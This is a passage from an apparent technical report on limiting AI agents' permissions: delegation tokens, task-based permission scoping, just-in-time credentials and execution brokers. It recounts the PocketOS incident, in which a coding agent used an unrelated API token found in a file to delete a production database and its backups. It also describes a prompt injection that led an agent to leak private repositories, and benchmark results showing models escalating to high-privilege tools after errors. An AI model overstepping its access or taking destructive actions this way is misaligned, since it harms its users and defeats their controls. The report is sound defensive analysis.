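The tokens are better suited to keeping permissions from growing as a request moves between programs than to narrowing them for sub-agents. A program that passes the token on unaltered also passes on all of its permissions, so the database sub-agent would receive a token that still allows the restart. The token service may issue a replacement with less scope, though never more, and the replacement must keep the same user and transaction number. But Tulshibagwale and colleagues caution that replacing tokens may defeat their main purpose. The tokens also don't prevent replay.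 A thief who copies one can use it until it expires, so the draft calls for lifetimes of minutes or less.

The basic token has no dedicated field for an agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an "actor" field for the agent and a "principal" field for the person or system that set it to work.

### The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant

Transaction Tokens are valid only within one trust domain, a group of systems under common security policies. If the billing agent needs to update a ticket at an outside supplier, the supplier has no reason to accept the company's internal tokens. It probably does accept the company's staff logins, however, and Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, make use of that existing trust. (JWT stands for JSON Web Token, the format of the token shown earlier.) The process, informally called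 Cross-App Access, works as follows:

1. The engineer logs in to the agent through the company's identity provider, which gives the agent's software a signed statement of who she is.
2. The software sends that statement back to the identity provider and asks for a grant to use at the ticket service.
3. If company policy allows it, the identity provider signs a grant containing the engineer's identifier, the agent software's identifier at the ticket service, the address of that service's authorisation server and an expiry time.
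4. The software presents the grant to the ticket service's authorisation server.
5. That server checks the grant, applies its own policy and issues an access token, which the agent uses to update the ticket.

With an ordinary OAuth connection, the engineer would approve a consent screen at the ticket service, and the company's identity provider would have no record of the link between the two applications. The grant moves the decision to allow the connection to the identity provider, where an administrator can see and block it. The ticket service still controls which permissions to give. The engineer has one fewer screen to click through, but she also loses a chance to notice an unexpected connection by the agent.

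The grant is a specific form of a more general method for preserving information about the user as a request crosses from one organisation to another. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method.

### Status of the standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has finished only some of this work. Its drafts expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them.

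| Specification | Status |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange | Published in January 2020 |
| Identity and Authorization Chaining | Draft of 19 July 2026, approved and in the queue for publication |
| Transaction Tokens | Working-group draft of 30 July 2026, on which the group has reached consensus but which it has not yet sent to the IETF's steering group |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Working-group draft of 21 May 2026, with an expiry date of 22 November |
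| Transaction Tokens For Agents | Individual draft of May 2026 that no working group had adopted |

The published standard covers the exchange in the billing example, including the "act" field. But McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications give no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across different kinds of token. Two suppliers could both follow the standards and still be unable to interpret each other's records of who was acting for whom.

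Many people are trying to fill the gap. In June 2026, the IETF working group's document page, *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)*, listed 46 related documents in addition to the group's own. They included the individual proposals "Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0", "Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains" and "Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains". A company that builds on one of these proposals now may have to replace it later.

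### Cases that delegation does not cover

Many older applications accept only a username and password and cannot read a token that names both a user and an agent. The company can put a gateway in front of such an application to check the token and then log in with a shared account from the PAM vault. The application's log will again show only "billing-admin", so investigators will need the gateway's records to identify the engineer and the agent. The gateway also has to enforce any limits on what the engineer may see, because the application treats every request as coming from the same account. Newer tools can have a similar gap. South noted in October 2025 that the Model Context Protocol had not fully standardised how a tool server proves to the system behind it that it is acting for an agent, so companies often had to write their own solutions.

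Delegating authority is harder when several users share an agent. Suppose three engineers and a contractor share a chat channel with the billing agent, and one engineer asks which customers have overdue invoices. She is allowed to see that list, but the contractor is not, and everyone in the channel will see the agent's answer. Limiting the agent to what all four are allowed to see would protect the list, but make the agent less useful each time someone with fewer permissions joined. The agent could reply to the engineer privately, but it would then have to keep the answer out of its later messages to the group. A token with one subject cannot express any of these restrictions, and South's paper found no popular protocol that supports shared agents.

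An agent can also combine information that its user is allowed to see separately but not together. Suppose an analyst is allowed to read invoice amounts with the customers' names removed, and a delivery schedule that includes names and dates. The agent could match the dates to work out what each customer pays. Every query would pass the intersection rule, because the rule checks one permission at a time.

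Database researchers have long studied a similar problem, in which someone deduces a protected fact from several harmless queries. Surapani and colleagues note that the defences developed for databases, such as adding random noise to the results, don't transfer directly to agents that combine many kinds of data in ordinary language. They suggest tracking where each piece of data came from, limiting the number of queries or requiring human approval for sensitive conclusions, but they count the problem among the main unsolved gaps. A patient analyst could match the two lists by hand, but an agent may do it in seconds while answering a different question, and put the result in a report that the analyst forwards to colleagues.

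## Deciding which permissions a task needs

To apply the intersection rule, an authorisation server can look up what the engineer may do and what the billing agent may do. It also needs a record of what access the repair requires, and nobody has written one. Least privilege, the rule that an identity gets only the access its task requires, depends on such a record.

The billing agent chooses its steps as it runs, so the permissions it needs depend on what it finds. It has to read a table and restart a service if a malformed record broke the report, or delete files if the disk is full. The IETF's *Authorization use cases* (2026), a draft from August, notes that the exact permissions may emerge only as an agent plans and carries out its steps. Written instructions don't settle which permissions are needed either. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues,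 2026) points out that an agent's "skills" only describe how to reach a goal, so one skill can produce different tool calls.

### Four ways to set permissions

Role-based access control attaches permissions to a role, such as "billing repair agent", and gives all of them to whoever holds it. Attribute-based access control checks facts about the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances. For example, a rule might let agents owned by billing operations restart the report service at night if an incident ticket is open. A company can also have a program predict the permissions from the wording of the request, or start the agent with very little access and grant more when it asks.

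| Method | When it is too narrow | When it is too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed role | Unusual jobs wait until an administrator changes the role | Every task exposes everything the role might ever need |
| Attribute-based rules | A missing fact, such as a ticket nobody opened, blocks legitimate work | Any task that meets the conditions gets the access, needed or not |
| Prediction from the request | The task stops partway | One task has excess access until it ends |
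| Widening on request | Users face constant prompts | Users approve large increases to get on with their work |

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) illustrates the risk of broad permissions with a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores source code. A common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarising one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools. In an attack reported in 2025, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token restricted to reading the one repository would have prevented this, but it would have been useless for the user's next job, fixing a failing build.

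Asking the user each time has its own weakness, since someone who approves nearly every request is likely to approve a bad one too. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most of those requests may well have been reasonable.

### Predicting permissions from the request

The most detailed test of prediction is in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, by independent researcher Halil Burak Noyan (2026), which proposes three layers. A role ceiling limits the permissions that an agent in each department may hold. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, reads the task request and predicts which permissions the task needs. A set of rules forbids dangerous combinations of permissions. The agent receives only permissions that pass all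 three layers.

To test this, Noyan had a language model write 600 requests that staff might make at an invented software company with six departments. A separate run labelled each request with the minimum it needed from a list of 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. The model that wrote the requests never saw this list, so the requests could not be tailored to it. Noyan then labelled 60 of the requests independently. The two sets of labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.917, although Noyan also judged the disagreements.

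The exercise exposed errors in the role ceilings before any classifier existed. In 46 cases, a plausible request needed access that its department's ceiling excluded. Finance staff, for instance, had no access to the issue tracker they would need for routine work. Noyan widened some ceilings and clarified the company's policy where the request was improper, and a new run produced only three such cases. Real companies' roles presumably contain similar gaps, which staff discover as individual tasks fail.

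The evaluation followed in September. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. The classifier gives each permission a confidence score, and riskier permissions need a higher score. Noyan compared it with a simple word-frequency method and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model given six examples.

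| Result on 100 test tasks | Word frequency | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given at least one unnecessary permission | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks denied at least one necessary permission | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Precision, averaged over permissions | 0.765 | 0.842 | 0.897 |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed. Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for using the system to block access: precision of at least 0.90, and fewer than 10% of tasks missing a necessary permission. None of the tested settings met both. Stricter thresholds raised RoBERTa-large's precision to 0.941 but left 27% of tasks without a permission they needed. Handling external email with a fixed list of approved recipients gave almost the same precision, 0.940, and left only 18% of tasks without a necessary permission.

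At a company running 8,000 tasks a day, a 21% rate would mean 1,680 tasks a day in which the agent stops or asks for more permissions. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 30% due to statistical error alone. Noyan suggests an observe-only mode, in which the agent keeps its full role permissions and the system logs each tool call it would have refused. Because the system doesn't block any calls, this mode avoids interruptions but provides no protection.

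The reduction in access was still large. Noyan weighted each permission from one to three points by risk, for a total of 31 points across all 15. The role ceiling alone left an average of 22.35 points per task, a cut of 27.9%. The classifier alone left 4.89, of which only 0.53 was unnecessary, and the two together cut the total by 84.4%. These percentages need careful interpretation because they also count necessary permissions that the system removed, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%.

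The rules against combinations target what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. One rule removes web access from agents that can read a database, except in the data department. When the rules were applied after the classifier, they never removed any permissions. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules cut the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't use both permissions in the forbidden pair, so Noyan recommends applying the rules when an agent tries to use the second permission.

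Noyan lists other limits. The requests are synthetic and all legitimate, so the study doesn't show how the classifier performs under attack. The study trained and tested the classifier on the same six departments, so it may have learned only what each department usually asks for. The classifier also reads only the opening request, but an agent investigating an incident might begin with the ticket and then find that it needs the source code and a place to run it.

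### Keeping the agent out of the decision

The classifier's limited input is also its main protection. It sets permissions based on the engineer's request before the billing agent reads a hostile note in the database. The agent may then try to email the customer table, but it has no permission to send email and no way to influence the classifier. If the agent could request permissions itself, a compromised agent could invent a convincing reason for each one.

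This separation also lets a small model constrain a much more capable one, because the classifier only has to classify a short request from a person, and that doesn't become harder as agents improve. Noyan trained it in about 14 minutes on one modest graphics processor.

An attacker who can alter the request can still defeat the scheme. If the engineer pastes in a customer's email that contains an attacker's text, the classifier reads that text as part of her request, and Noyan expects it to grant too much on such input. The role ceiling then limits the damage. Sub-agents create a similar risk. If the billing agent writes the task description for its sub-agent, a compromised billing agent can request whatever its own ceiling allows. A company could avoid this by predicting the sub-agent's permissions from the engineer's original request.

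### Choosing among permitted tools

An agent with well-chosen permissions may still use more privilege than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, three ordinary and three with higher privilege. Any of the six can complete the task. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system, or bypass that system's checks by writing directly to the employee database.

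The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call succeeds. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models made such choices in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

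Tool failures caused much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 began with a high-privilege tool in only five scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after one ordinary tool failed, and in 35 after two failed. A human administrator under pressure might do the same, but agents constantly encounter temporary errors, and there may be nobody watching when they do.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its over-privileged rate. The rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% for one small model but rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for another. Training aimed at privilege worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%. However, most companies cannot retrain the models they rent. The benchmark's tools and errors are also simulated, so its percentages don't predict a deployed agent's rate.

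### Showing privilege to the agent

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa attribute part of the problem to the planner, the component that chooses an agent's next action, usually lacking information about how much authority each option requires. Their proposal, elastic least privilege, gives the planner a measure of that authority for each option.

The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within an outer boundary set by its owner. Each borrowed permission has a weight: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Every minute, the agent's borrowed permissions use up part of a slowly refilling budget, in proportion to their weights. If the budget runs out, the agent loses all its borrowed permissions.

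The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of properties, in this case untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that communicates externally or changes something. The system multiplies the price by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of these properties the session already has. The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the system always refuses the third. Repeated requests also raise the price.

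In the worked example, an agent fixing a public repository has already read untrusted comments, which multiplies its base rate by 1.5, so reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second property and raises the multiplier to 3, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The agent uses 93 units if it reads first, borrows write access only for the fix and then returns it, compared with 240 if it borrows both permissions for 20 minutes from the start. These figures come from a simulation with illustrative parameters.

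In a second simulated case, a malicious instruction makes the agent collect private code and try to publish it. The ban on combining these two actions stops the publication, while the budget only limits how many private repositories the agent can hold access to and for how long. The ban still applies after the agent gives up its access, because the agent may retain what it read.

Applied strictly, the same ban would stop the billing repair, because the database contains untrusted notes from customers and sensitive financial records, and restarting a service changes the system. The company would have to approve an exception or restrict the agent to a table without notes or financial records.

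The limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation, provided that every route to company systems goes through the service that issues permissions. Showing the agent how much of its budget each permission uses is less certain to work, since a language model has no inherent reason to save its budget. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this kind of display in October. They ran all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models, adding a note such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description but enforcing no limits. In other runs they added an instruction to prefer low privilege and to retry at the same level after an error.

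The largest drop from the notes alone was in Qwen3.5-397B:

| What the model received | Used high privilege too early | Used high privilege at any point | Finished without high privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The notes about privilege halved the early use of powerful tools but barely changed whether the model eventually used one. The model tried all three ordinary tools, received three temporary errors and then used a powerful tool, although retrying any of the ordinary ones would have worked. Four models followed this pattern. Notes about response time, in the same format, did not reduce early use in any of the eight models, so the information about privilege itself had an effect.

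Combining the notes with the instruction wasn't always best. GPT-5.2 finished 68.9% of scenarios safely with the instruction alone and 65.8% with both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated but often stopped and reported the errors. The benchmark counts this as failing to finish, though many companies would prefer it. The notes also separated ordinary tools from powerful ones perfectly, and real labels may be less accurate. Because the test had no budget or enforcement, most of elastic least privilege remains untested. For now, the instruction is an easy addition to a system that limits access by other means.

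### How detailed a permission should be

In Noyan's study, "read a database" alone accounted for 34% of the classifier's risk-weighted excess. The label covers both a harmless status table and a list of customers' debts, so even a perfect classifier would grant too much. For the billing report, a company could write the permissions at three levels of detail:

| Level | Reading | Restarting |
|---|---|---|
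| System | Read the billing database | Administer the billing server |
| Table | Read the table "report_runs" | Restart the report service |
| Operation with arguments | Read three columns for one night, up to 500 rows | Restart the report service once |

System-level permissions expose the customers' notes and let the agent stop the payment service. Table-level permissions prevent both. The most detailed permissions also keep the agent from reading other nights' records or restarting the service repeatedly.

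An ordinary OAuth scope such as "read" cannot easily express that much. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a standard way for a program to send a structured description instead, in a field called "authorization_details". The agent's software might send this:

```
[
  {
    "type": "https://example.com/billing-query",
    "locations": ["https://billing-db.example.com"],
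    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "report_runs",
    "columns": ["run_id", "status", "error_code"],
    "run_date": "2026-12-07",
    "max_rows": 500
  },
  {
    "type": "https://example.com/service-control",
    "locations": ["https://billing-server.example.com"],
    "actions": ["restart"],
    "identifier": "report-service",
    "max_uses": 1
  }
]
```

The standard requires "type", which determines what else the object may contain. It also offers "locations", "actions" and "identifier" as common fields. The company invented the other four fields for this example.

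Every action in an object applies at every location in that object, as in a token exchange, so the request uses two objects. The authorisation server must refuse any object with an unknown type, an unknown field or an invalid value. A misspelt "max_rows" therefore produces an error instead of an unlimited query. The server can put the approved details in the agent's token so that the database or a gateway can enforce them.

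To make permissions this precise, someone has to define each type, write the code that enforces it and know the right arguments before the agent begins. If the fault turns out to have started two nights earlier, the agent needs another permission. Table-level permission is probably enough for the billing agent's reads, but the restart permission should be specified in full because a restart can interrupt customers and has few arguments.

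### The missing vocabulary

Lodderstedt and colleagues let each service define what the fields in the example mean, so "write" may include "read" in one service and not in another. As a result, there is no standard way to tell which of two arbitrary requests would grant more access. An authorisation server has to make that comparison to calculate an intersection or to check that a sub-agent's permissions have shrunk, so it needs separate rules for each type.

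Platforms also divide privilege differently. GitHub ranks its repository roles as Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin, while Amazon Web Services sorts actions into List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management. People disagree even when they use the same scale. When an independent rater classified 150 of the ToolPrivBench tools as read, write or administer, the rater's labels matched the researchers' for 82% of the tools. Most of the disagreements were about whether a tool wrote data or administered a system.

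Tools have no standard boundaries either. One supplier may offer a single tool that accepts any database command, and another a separate tool for each table. Permission to use "the database tool" would then give an agent very different access depending on the supplier. The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach hints about a tool's effects, but the October study found no evaluation of whether agents use them.

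*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (Zehavi, 2026), a working-group draft from 23 August, proposes that programs look up the definition of each authorisation type instead of relying on private agreements. In slides for an IETF meeting in Vienna, Zehavi also asks whether a service could answer a failed request by describing the missing permission. This would help an agent recover from the failure, but it would also show a compromised agent which permission to request. In June, the OpenID Foundation (2026) approved drafts on authorising Model Context Protocol tools and on handling actions that a policy cannot allow until a condition is met, such as someone's approval.

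Purposes are harder to standardise than fields. A colleague asked to "repair the billing report" would know roughly what the job allows, but a server has to be given a list of tables and services. One company may classify the job as "billing maintenance" and a supplier may classify it as "incident response", with different permissions for each category. Until they agree on what these categories allow, a company can enforce a purpose only by translating it into permissions for its own systems.

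## Issuing credentials only when they are needed

A company can set an agent's permissions carefully and still lose control if the agent finds a more powerful credential in a file. This happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests its software, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the company's cloud provider, Railway.

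The agent needed an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation in Railway's API. The agent sent a single request to delete the volume, and the API carried it out without requiring confirmation. Within nine seconds, the request had deleted the production database and the volume's backups, which Railway stored in the same volume. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

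When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards and may have no access to what produced its choice. The token and the request are better documented, and Railway confirms both.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's response in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API. It also keeps offsite backups in case of disaster, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*,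 reports that the restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane. But after an API deletion on 13 April, a Railway employee told another customer in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

The deletion took place on Friday 24 April. Crane, writing on Saturday, said it happened "yesterday afternoon" and called 23 April the day before the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives the same date. Leib's article implies that the deletion happened on Saturday, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) appears under 27 April. The OECD entry's AI-generated summary reports significant data loss and omits the recovery, although Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) describes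 the restoration as apparently complete.

### Which PAM measures would have helped

| Measure | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Keeping the token in a vault the agent cannot open | Prevents the deletion, because the file contains no token |
| A token that allows only domain changes | Prevents the deletion, but Railway had no such token |
| A token for the staging environment only | Probably prevents it, unless staging and production shared the volume |
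| A token that expires after 15 minutes | Probably prevents it, because the domain work was already over |
| A separate account for the agent | No effect alone, because the agent used someone else's token |
| Session recording | No effect on the deletion, though it helps the investigation |

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how far Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane says they had no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says customers could limit a token to one workspace or project, or even one environment, but that the token creation process didn't make this choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* documentation lists these narrower tokens and warns that an account token can do anything its owner can. But Crane is right that tokens couldn't be limited by operation. Months later, when dimau asked for a read-only token to give an agent in *Recommended way to work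 with Railway through AI Agents*, the accepted answer was that Railway had none.

A vault protects only the credentials that someone thinks to put in it. Crane thought of the PocketOS token as one for domain names, and says the company would never have stored it had anyone known what else it could do. A company that moved its administrator passwords into a PAM system could easily have left the file containing such a token where it was. It would also have to search its machines for forgotten credentials and check what each one can do, rather than what its creator made it for.

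The 48-hour delay and the offsite backups determined how much PocketOS lost in the end, though they aren't PAM measures. A rule requiring someone to approve deletions might also have stopped the request.

### One task with just-in-time access

The token in the file was an example of standing privilege, access that stays available whether or not anyone is using it. Under just-in-time access, a company grants access for one task and withdraws it when the task or a time limit ends. If an agent has no privileged access at all between tasks, it has zero standing privilege. For the billing report, the process might work like this:

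1. The agent's software proves its identity to a credential broker, a service that uses or issues credentials for agents so that they never hold a lasting secret. It could use the one-hour SPIFFE certificate for this.
2. It requests permission to read the table "report_runs", and includes the task number and the token that names the engineer.
3. The broker passes the request to a policy decision point, the service that answers whether a given identity may take a given action now. This service checks the permissions of the engineer, the agent and the task, and perhaps whether an incident ticket is open.
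4. If the answer is yes, the broker creates a temporary database account with a random password. The account can read that one table for 15 minutes.
5. The agent's software logs in and runs its queries. It gives the model the results but not the password.
6. When the task ends or the 15 minutes run out, the broker deletes the account. Many databases check a password only at login, so the broker also has to close any open connection.

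The agent then makes a separate request to restart the report service.

The third step matters most. If the PocketOS agent had asked a broker for permission to delete a production volume, and the broker granted every request, it would have issued a short-lived credential and the database would still have been lost. The policy has to compare the request with the task, and a task in staging gives no reason to delete anything in production. Surapani and colleagues want the check to cover the request's arguments, the evidence of where the request came from, and the chain of delegation.

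They also warn that limiting how long a credential lasts is a poor substitute for limiting what it is used for. A token may outlast its task or expire halfway through it. A call that was reasonable as the first step of a task may not be reasonable as the fiftieth. But if agents ask people for access too often, people tire of it and choose "remember my approval", which restores standing privilege.

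### Handing over a secret or making the call

A vault can give the agent the password itself. This is easy to add to existing software, and the agent can use any feature of the service it logs in to. But if the password enters the model's input, it may end up in the conversation log, at the model's provider or in a file the agent writes, and a prompt injection could make the agent send it elsewhere. Changing the password after the session, as Waltermire and colleagues' laboratory system did, limits how long those copies work.

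A broker can instead keep the password and act on the agent's behalf. When the agent asks it to restart the report service, the broker logs in to the billing server, restarts the service and returns only the result, so the agent has no password to leak. The broker can also reject requests with particular arguments, which helps when a service's own permissions are too coarse. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in a broker that forwarded only domain changes, the agent could have used the token only to change domains, whatever else Railway's API allowed.

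This takes more work, because someone has to write code for the broker to handle each service and maintain it as the service changes. The broker also has access to all the data that passes through it. And an agent under an attacker's influence can still request any call the broker permits, so keeping the secret from the agent prevents its theft but not its misuse.

The broker can reasonably make the few calls that change systems or delete data itself, and issue the agent temporary credentials for reading. Direct access is more useful for reading, because an agent may run dozens of different queries, and a read-only account that lasts 15 minutes is less dangerous if its credentials leak.

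### The first credential

The agent has to prove its identity before the broker will give it anything, which usually takes a credential. If the company stores a permanent key to the broker in the agent's configuration file, it has replaced many secrets with one that unlocks them all. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox. They propose separating the credential that identifies the program from the authority to act. The credential only lets the agent request access, and the agent gets authority only after a check on the user, the policy and the particular call. A thief with the credential would still have to get a request past that check.

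The company must also deliver the first credential without leaving a secret in a file. SPIRE can do this on a cloud server. Where that is impossible, an administrator can give a new agent a single-use code. If a thief uses the code first, the agent's attempt fails, which at least reveals the theft.

On a laptop, the engineer can start the process by logging in. Abdelwahab writes that customers of Railway's MCP server log in through a browser and choose which projects the agent's software may access. The software then receives short-lived tokens, none of which are stored on disk. An agent with a command line can still ignore the server and use any token it finds, as the one at PocketOS did, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

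Each of these methods relies on something already trustworthy, whether the cloud provider's signature or a person's login. Surapani and colleagues list the first credential as an open problem for agents that run outside infrastructure the company controls.

### Proof-of-possession tokens

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. A proof-of-possession token works only for a program that also holds a particular cryptographic key. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth standard from 2023, adds this requirement to ordinary web requests.

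The agent's software generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When it requests a token, it sends a proof signed with that key, and the authorisation server links the token to a fingerprint of the public key. For each later call, the software signs a new proof containing the request's type and address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks that the proof matches the call and comes from the key linked to the token. Someone who copies the token from a log cannot produce that proof without the private key.

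If Crane's domain token had required a key held on another machine, the agent could not have used the token. If the key had been on the same laptop under the same user account, the agent might have used the token and key together, or run the command-line program that had access to them. Storing the key in a security chip stops a thief from copying it, but a program on the machine may still be able to get signatures from the chip.

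DPoP also leaves the body of the request unsigned. Railway's API receives different operations at one address and reads the operation's name from the body, as the request Crane published shows. An attacker who intercepted a call to add a domain before it arrived could therefore change it to delete a volume, and the proof would still be valid.

*Agent Authenticator* (November 2026) proposes that the agent sign the action itself, using a key tied to hardware. Each signature also covers a challenge from the service, a counter that must always rise, and a fingerprint of a "mandate", a statement that a person signs with an ordinary passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent's credential can be used for and when it expires. This would prevent the swap, but it wouldn't show that the action was sensible. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about proof of possession in general,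 which establishes control of a key but not that the model chose a tool for an authorised purpose.

### How much exposure remains

Suppose the billing agent needs 20 databases and services in a day. With standing access, it can reach all 20 around the clock. With just-in-time access, it can reach two of them for 15 minutes for each of its 40 daily tasks. A resource-hour is one resource open for one hour.

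| | Standing access | Just-in-time access |
|---|---|---|
| Resource-hours a day | 20 × 24 = 480 | 40 × 2 × 0.25 = 20 |
| Hours a day with at least one live credential | 24 | 40 × 0.25 = 10, if tasks do not overlap |
| Resources open during a task | 20 | 2 |

Resource-hours fall by about 96%, but the time the agent holds any live credential falls by only 58%, from 24 hours to 10. A thief who copied the agent's credentials at a random moment would have a 42% chance of getting a working one, though it would open two resources instead of 20.

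An attacker who controls the agent all day gains much more than one would expect from the 96%, because the broker keeps issuing new credentials, which the attacker can use as they arrive. By evening, the credentials for those 40 tasks may have given the attacker access to all 20 resources. The short lifetime also does little to limit the damage from an agent's own mistakes, since a deletion that takes nine seconds could run 100 times in a 15-minute window.

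Access to a harmless status table counts as much towards resource-hours as access to the payroll, so a company would do better to calculate resource-hours separately for its most sensitive systems. Withdrawing access when a 12-minute task ends, instead of after the full 15 minutes, would reduce the total from 20 resource-hours to 16.

### A credential for one signed action

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, tie access to a single approved change. Agents in their design have no credentials for changing production systems. To restart the report service, the billing agent would submit a proposal that states the operation, the target and the exact parameters. A separate approval layer, the subject of the companion paper *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), evaluates the proposal and signs a certificate for it. The agent's software then presents the certificate to the broker,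 which checks that:

- the signature is genuine and the certificate has not expired;
- the request matches the certificate's operation, target and parameters;
- the company has not changed its policy or cancelled the certificate since approval;
- the system is still close enough to the state it was in at approval;
- nobody has used the certificate before; and
- the platform, or a proxy under the broker's control, can enforce every limit in the certificate.

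If every check passes, the broker obtains a temporary credential, makes the change and signs a record of the result. A certificate for the report service cannot be used to restart the payment service. The broker marks a certificate as used before it makes the call. If the broker crashes and cannot establish whether the change happened, the agent needs a new approval, which avoids restarting the service twice.

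He and Yu built a prototype for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Kubernetes, a system for running programs in containers. They tested nine kinds of fault, including forged requests, reused certificates and altered parameters, with 1,000 cases of each. The broker rejected all 9,000. In the test that cut it off from the cancellation service, it began refusing requests only after five seconds, when its stored information expired. They also crashed the broker 50 times, and no change was made twice. These results show that the checks work as designed, but the researchers picked faults that the checks were meant to catch, so the tests reveal little about unanticipated attacks.

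A related September proposal, *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), tested the single-use rule more severely. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same grant arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded. The prototype kept its grants in memory, so a company running several copies of a broker would need a shared record that also limits each grant to one use. He and Yu use a database that rejects duplicates.

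Temporary AWS credentials last at least 15 minutes, so someone who stole one from the broker might be able to make the approved type of change more than once before the credential expired. The Kubernetes credentials last 60 seconds. The design covers only changes, and agents keep read-only access for gathering evidence, so a hijacked billing agent might still copy customers' notes.

The broker has no way to check whether an approved change is wise, so it will carry out a bad one if the approval layer signs it. It also works only if the platform refuses changes from everyone else, except people with emergency access. Railway's API would have accepted the token from the file even if PocketOS had installed a perfect broker.

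### Delay, static keys and the broker itself

The broker's checks take little time compared with an agent's work. He and Yu measured a median delay of 28.2 milliseconds for a change on Kubernetes and 136.9 milliseconds on AWS. Most of the AWS delay came from looking up the system's current state. If all 30 tool calls in a 12-minute billing task were AWS changes, the checks would add about four seconds. The AWS version handled up to 240 requests a second before Amazon began refusing them, far more than the roughly eight calls a second that the company's 200 agents make together. He and Yu accept that the design is too slow for systems that must react within microseconds.

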